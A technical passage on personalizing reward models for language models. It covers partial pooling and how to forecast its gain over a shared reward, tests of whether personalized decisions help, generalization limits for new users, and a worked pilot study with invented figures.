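Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when a decision depends on people with extreme preferences. One way is to group people by how often the shared reward mispredicts their choices and by how many answers they have given, then compare complete, partial and no pooling within each group. The grouping and the test should use different answers, because otherwise people with a few random answers would look like people with unusual tastes. If the model without pooling clearly predicts best for unusual people with moderate amounts of data, the prior is pulling them too hard toward the population,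 and a mixture prior or one with heavier tails might serve them better.

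## When is personalization worth doing?

Most developers who consider partial pooling already have a shared reward model. They need to know how much individual estimates would improve on it and whether the improvement is enough to justify using them.

### The gain over a shared reward

When people give ratings, complete pooling has an expected squared error of $\tau^2$ and partial pooling has one of $\sigma^2/(n+k)$. Since $\sigma^2 = k\tau^2$, the difference is

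$$\text{gain} = \tau^2 - \frac{k\tau^2}{n+k} = \tau^2 \times \frac{n}{n+k}$$

or the between-person variance times the shrinkage weight. The table shows the gain when the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Standard deviation between people | Most possible gain, $\tau^2$ | After 1 rating | After 4 | After 16 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 96 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 22 |
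| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 2 |

The gain is zero for someone who has given no ratings, and it can never exceed $\tau^2$, the error a shared estimate makes by ignoring differences between people. It shrinks quickly as people become more alike. When $n$ is much smaller than $k$, the gain is roughly $n\tau^4/\sigma^2$, so halving the standard deviation between people cuts it to about a sixteenth.

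Even a large gain can look small when measured by prediction error, because ratings contain noise that no method can remove. In the top row, 16 ratings per person reduce the typical error in predicting the next rating from 22.4 points to 20.5. Knowing everyone's tastes perfectly would reduce it only to 20.

If the prior is correct and known, partial pooling does at least as well on average as a shared reward, even for people who have given only one rating. Personalization is then worth doing if the improvement outweighs the drawbacks.

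This guarantee does not hold when $\tau^2$ is estimated from few people. Suppose the true standard deviation between people is 2, so $\tau^2$ is 4, and a developer has four ratings from each of 20 people. The estimate of $\tau^2$ then has a standard error of about 34. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the expected squared error is about 9.7, compared with 4 for the shared reward. With 1,000 people, an estimate one standard error too high would give roughly the same expected squared error as the shared reward.

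Raj's simulations show the same risk when differences are larger. With 100 raters, estimating the variance instead of knowing it raised the error by about 4% on average and nearly doubled it in the worst of 100 runs.

### Would choosing between two simple fits do as well?

A developer could skip partial pooling, fit both a shared reward and a separate reward for each person, and keep whichever predicts better. Some support for this comes from federated learning, which trains models on data that stay on people's own devices. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* that, for one of these two methods, worst-case error always shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve as data accumulate.

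They consider $m$ people with $N$ answers in total. The variable $R^2$ is the average squared distance between each person's best parameters and the overall average, so it plays the role of $\tau^2$. Up to constants, the shared fit has an error of $1/N + R^2$ and separate fits have an error of $m/N$, so the shared fit is best until $R^2$ exceeds about $m/N$. A developer can choose between the two fits by comparing them on test data, without knowing $R^2$.

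In the ratings model, partial pooling's advantage is greatest at the half-weight count, where it has half the error of either simple method. Choosing the better simple method therefore never gives more than twice the error of partial pooling. The theorem does not account for constant factors like this one, but Chen and colleagues warn that they are crucial in practice and that more sophisticated methods may do better.

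The theorem also assumes that people supply similar amounts of data, and that each person's loss function is curved enough to have one clear minimum. Reward data often violate both assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' logistic regression example, the second assumption requires more answers from each person than there are features, but the median PRISM participant has 19 comparisons. And if some users have given two answers and others 200, neither simple method suits everyone.

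Chen and colleagues also analysed FedProx, which penalizes each person's distance from a shared model, much as partial pooling does. They suspect that it attains the best rate at intermediate levels of disagreement, but they could not prove this with their technique.

### Forecasting the gain

Raj turned the gain formula into a forecast for PEBS, which gives each rater a slope and an offset. If $V_j$ is the variance of the reward scores that rater $j$ saw, the expected reduction in squared error over $J$ raters is

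$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\tau_\alpha^2 V_j\,\frac{n_j}{n_j + k_{\alpha j}} + \tau_\beta^2\,\frac{n_j}{n_j + k_\beta}\right], \qquad k_{\alpha j} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau_\alpha^2 V_j}, \qquad k_\beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau_\beta^2}$$

The first term is the gain from individual slopes, and the second is the gain from individual offsets. A developer can estimate the variances in a short pilot and calculate the gain as a percentage of the shared line's error.

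PRISM's offsets provide a rough check. Their variance is 115.7 and the noise variance is 552, so $k_\beta = 552/115.7 \approx 4.8$. With 49 ratings per person, personalizing the offsets should reduce squared error by about 105. The shared line has a squared error of 651, so the typical error should fall by about 8.4%. Raj measured a 7.5% reduction from offsets alone.

The table compares the full forecast with the measured reduction in error on five datasets.

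| Dataset | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8.43% | 8.58% |
| PluriHarms | 8.81% | 8.64% |
| OASST2, grouped by author | 8.37% | 8.33% |
| SHP, grouped by Reddit community | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| MultiPref | 17.96% | 0.47% |

The forecast was within 0.2 percentage points on the first four datasets, which all have continuous ratings. But these tests were fairly easy. Raj points out that the exact match on SHP is uninformative, because each community supplied so much data that shrinkage had almost no effect. The tests also predicted each rating from all the others in its group, as the formula assumes. Such a forecast may therefore be too high for new conversations, where the gain on PRISM was only 5.9%.

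The forecast failed completely on MultiPref, where annotators state their preferences on a five-point scale. Raj attributes the failure to answers that do not follow the normal distributions the model assumes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the expected squared error of a weighted average depends only on the variances when the errors are independent. The variance estimates were probably wrong too.

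The measured result is less surprising than the forecast because most of the gain from PEBS on PRISM came from offsets, which mean little when each answer is a comparison between two responses. An offset could capture a habit of favouring the first response, but not a preference for a certain kind of response. Developers should check a forecast for comparison data against held-out answers before relying on it.

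### Better predictions and better decisions

More accurate estimates help users only if they change what the system does. Suppose a system must choose between responses A and B, and there are three equally common types of people. The table shows how many points higher each type would rate A than B in three possible populations.

| Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | $\tau^2$ | Average gain from choosing for each person |
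|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 267 | 0 |
| −10 | 10 | 30 | 267 | 3.3 points |
| −20 | 0 | 20 | 267 | 6.7 points |

Tastes vary equally in all three populations, so partial pooling could improve predictions by the same amount in each. But in the first population A is best for everyone, and a shared reward already chooses it. In the last, a shared reward can't do better on average than always choosing A or always choosing B.

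If people's preferences for A over B follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the average gain in the rating of the chosen response is

$$s\,\big[\varphi(z) - z\,\Phi(-z)\big], \qquad s = \tau\sqrt{\omega}, \qquad z = \frac{|\mu|}{s}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve, $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability, and $s$ is the standard deviation of people's pooled estimates. With a $\tau$ of 10 and a shrinkage weight of 0.5, personalization reduces squared error by 50, regardless of the average difference between A and B. The gain in rating is 2.8 points if A and B are equally good on average, 0.25 if A is 10 points better, and 0.005 if A is 20 points better.

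Differences in taste should matter more often when there are more responses to choose from. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as length. They picked the best of up to 40 responses using a shared reward, and again using a personalized one. Users preferred the personalized pick more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses.

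Pair accuracy is a poor guide to such gains. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's ranking accuracy is often a poor predictor of how well a language model performs after training on its rewards, because some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful. Measures that account for the harm of each error usually predicted performance better, but their correlation with it could still be weak. Raj cites a finding by Rezk and colleagues that, for personalized rewards, the accuracy of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the accuracy of the systems using them. More information about a user does not reliably help either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the benefit of giving reward models a user's profile depended on the underlying language model.

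It is therefore better to test the decisions themselves. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, test whether the best personalized rule would produce better outcomes than the best single option for everyone:

$$\psi = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, \pi(x))\big] - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, a)\big]$$

The rule $\pi$ assigns an option to each person according to their characteristics $x$, and $r$ is the average outcome. Choosing the best rule and measuring its benefit $\psi$ on the same data would exaggerate the benefit, because the rule that scores best does so partly by luck. Li and Brunskill therefore divide the data into six parts. They use some to choose the rule and the best single option, others to model outcomes, and one to measure the difference between the rule and that option. They rotate the parts' roles, repeat the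 process with many random divisions, and combine the results.

| Setting | People | Estimated benefit of personalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Job training, with some outcomes altered to create a benefit | 10,214 | $10.10 ± $2.77 in weekly wages |
| Treatments for depression | 647 | Not significant |
| Encouragement to finish online courses | 199,517 | 0.18 ± 0.26 percentage points |
| Joke recommendations | 48,447 | 0.134 ± 0.021 on a scale of 5 |

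A single random split of the data was much less reliable. For depression, 8% of splits showed a significant benefit, although earlier studies had found none.

The joke task is the closest to what a reward model does, since it uses people's ratings of 90 jokes to choose among ten others. Personalization had a clear but modest benefit there.

Li and Brunskill assume that one option is best for the population as a whole, so their guarantee doesn't cover an evenly divided population, where personalization may help most. A nonsignificant result also applies only to the type of rule they tested. The test needs a limited set of options, so a developer could use it to choose between a few response styles but not among all possible responses.

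### Learning about new people

A personalized reward must also work for people who were not in the training data. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss across the population. With $m$ people giving $n$ answers each, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

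with probability $1-\delta$. Here $W$ is the average variance of the loss within a person and $B$ is the variance of the average loss between people. If $W$ is 0.04, $B$ is 0.01 and the probability is 95%, the limits are:

| People | Answers each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

More answers from the same 100 people hardly help, because those people may not represent everyone else. For a fixed number of answers, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person.

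The limit describes how well a given model's performance carries over to the population, which requires data from many people. Learning each person's tastes requires repeated answers from the same person, so the limit is consistent with the earlier finding that one answer per person cannot reveal $\tau^2$. The limit also assumes that the people in the data are a random sample of future users, which volunteers may not be.

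Barreto and colleagues' simulations show how much predictions for new users depend on the reward model's features. When they trained the features using data that identified who gave each answer, the model correctly predicted about 70% of a new simulated user's choices after ten examples. Adapting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than the shared reward, even though users' tastes differed greatly. A developer who finds that individual terms don't help on an existing model's features should therefore try other features before concluding that users agree.

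In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies how quickly a system can learn people's rewards while serving them. Each reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and the system must learn both the features and the weights. Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, the total reward lost to wrong choices stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, this loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

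Diversity here means that users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change someone's best response. If nobody in the data cares about humour, the system cannot learn what is funny from their choices. Disagreements that never change the best response do not add to diversity in this sense.

The theorem assumes that the set of users is fixed and that each user's best response to every prompt beats the alternatives by some minimum margin. The margin assumption is strong, because near-ties are common, and it may be the main reason the theorem holds. With a guaranteed margin, any sufficiently accurate reward picks the right response, and Kang's result for learning from an existing dataset doesn't need the diversity condition.

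The theorem is about how fast the system learns, so it doesn't establish that personalization is worth doing. Learning may also be slow in practice. In Kang's simulation with ten users, the system still made occasional mistakes after 100,000 rounds, or about 10,000 per user.

### A pilot with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether to personalize answer length. The invented figures below show how they could find out with a pilot study.

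1. **Set a threshold before collecting data.** The developer decides that personalization must raise the average rating of the chosen answer by at least 1 point out of 100 when length is the main difference between the options.

2. **Estimate the variances.** The developer recruits 200 people who resemble its users. Each rates a long and a short answer to the same 20 questions, and the developer subtracts the short answer's rating from the long one's. It sets aside four questions for testing. On the other 16, people prefer long answers by 5 points on average. After subtracting each question's average, one person's differences vary around their own mean with a variance of 900, and people's means have a variance of 156. Noise accounts for 900/16, or 56, of that, so $\tau^2$ is about 100, with a standard error of 16, and $k$ is 9.

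3. **Calculate the gain at the number of answers users will really give.** The developer expects a typical user to answer six questions.

| Questions answered | Shrinkage weight | Gain in squared error | Gain in rating of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.25 points |
| 6 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |

After six questions, the system would give short answers to about 21% of users and raise the average rating by 0.8 points. Allowing for two standard errors in $\tau^2$, the gain could be between 0.3 and 1.2 points. If length is a close call on only a quarter of ordinary prompts, the gain across all prompts is about 0.2 points.

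4. **Run the on/off test.** On the four held-out questions, the shared estimate should have a squared error of about 1,000. Adding each person's own deviation, estimated from 16 questions, should reduce this to 936, and using a stranger's should raise it to 1,064. The expected reduction of 64 has a standard error of about 19, so the pilot is large enough to detect it. If the measured reduction is close to zero, the developer shouldn't trust the forecast. It should then plant a taste of about the estimated size in the data, as Eldagla and colleagues did with stronger ones, to check that its reward model can detect it.

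5. **Check the decisions and the groups.** The developer shows people the answers chosen by the shared and personalized rewards, without revealing which is which, wherever the two differ. It should also check that no group does worse. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, measure the benefit for each group separately and take the smallest as the result. They show that some datasets are too small for such a test. With eight groups of 25 people, the standard error in this pilot would be about 55 for each group, almost as large as the expected gain.

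6. **Compare the gain with the costs.** If each question takes a minute, six questions from each of 100,000 users take up 10,000 hours of their time. The developer must also store a record of each person's tastes, protect it, and update it as tastes and the shared model change.

In this example, the typical user doesn't meet the threshold, but anyone who answers at least nine questions does. The developer could keep the shared reward for most people and personalize only for the heaviest users, if there are enough of them to justify the upkeep. The developer should also consider spending the same effort on the shared reward, which accounted for all the improvement that Eldagla and colleagues found on Community Alignment.
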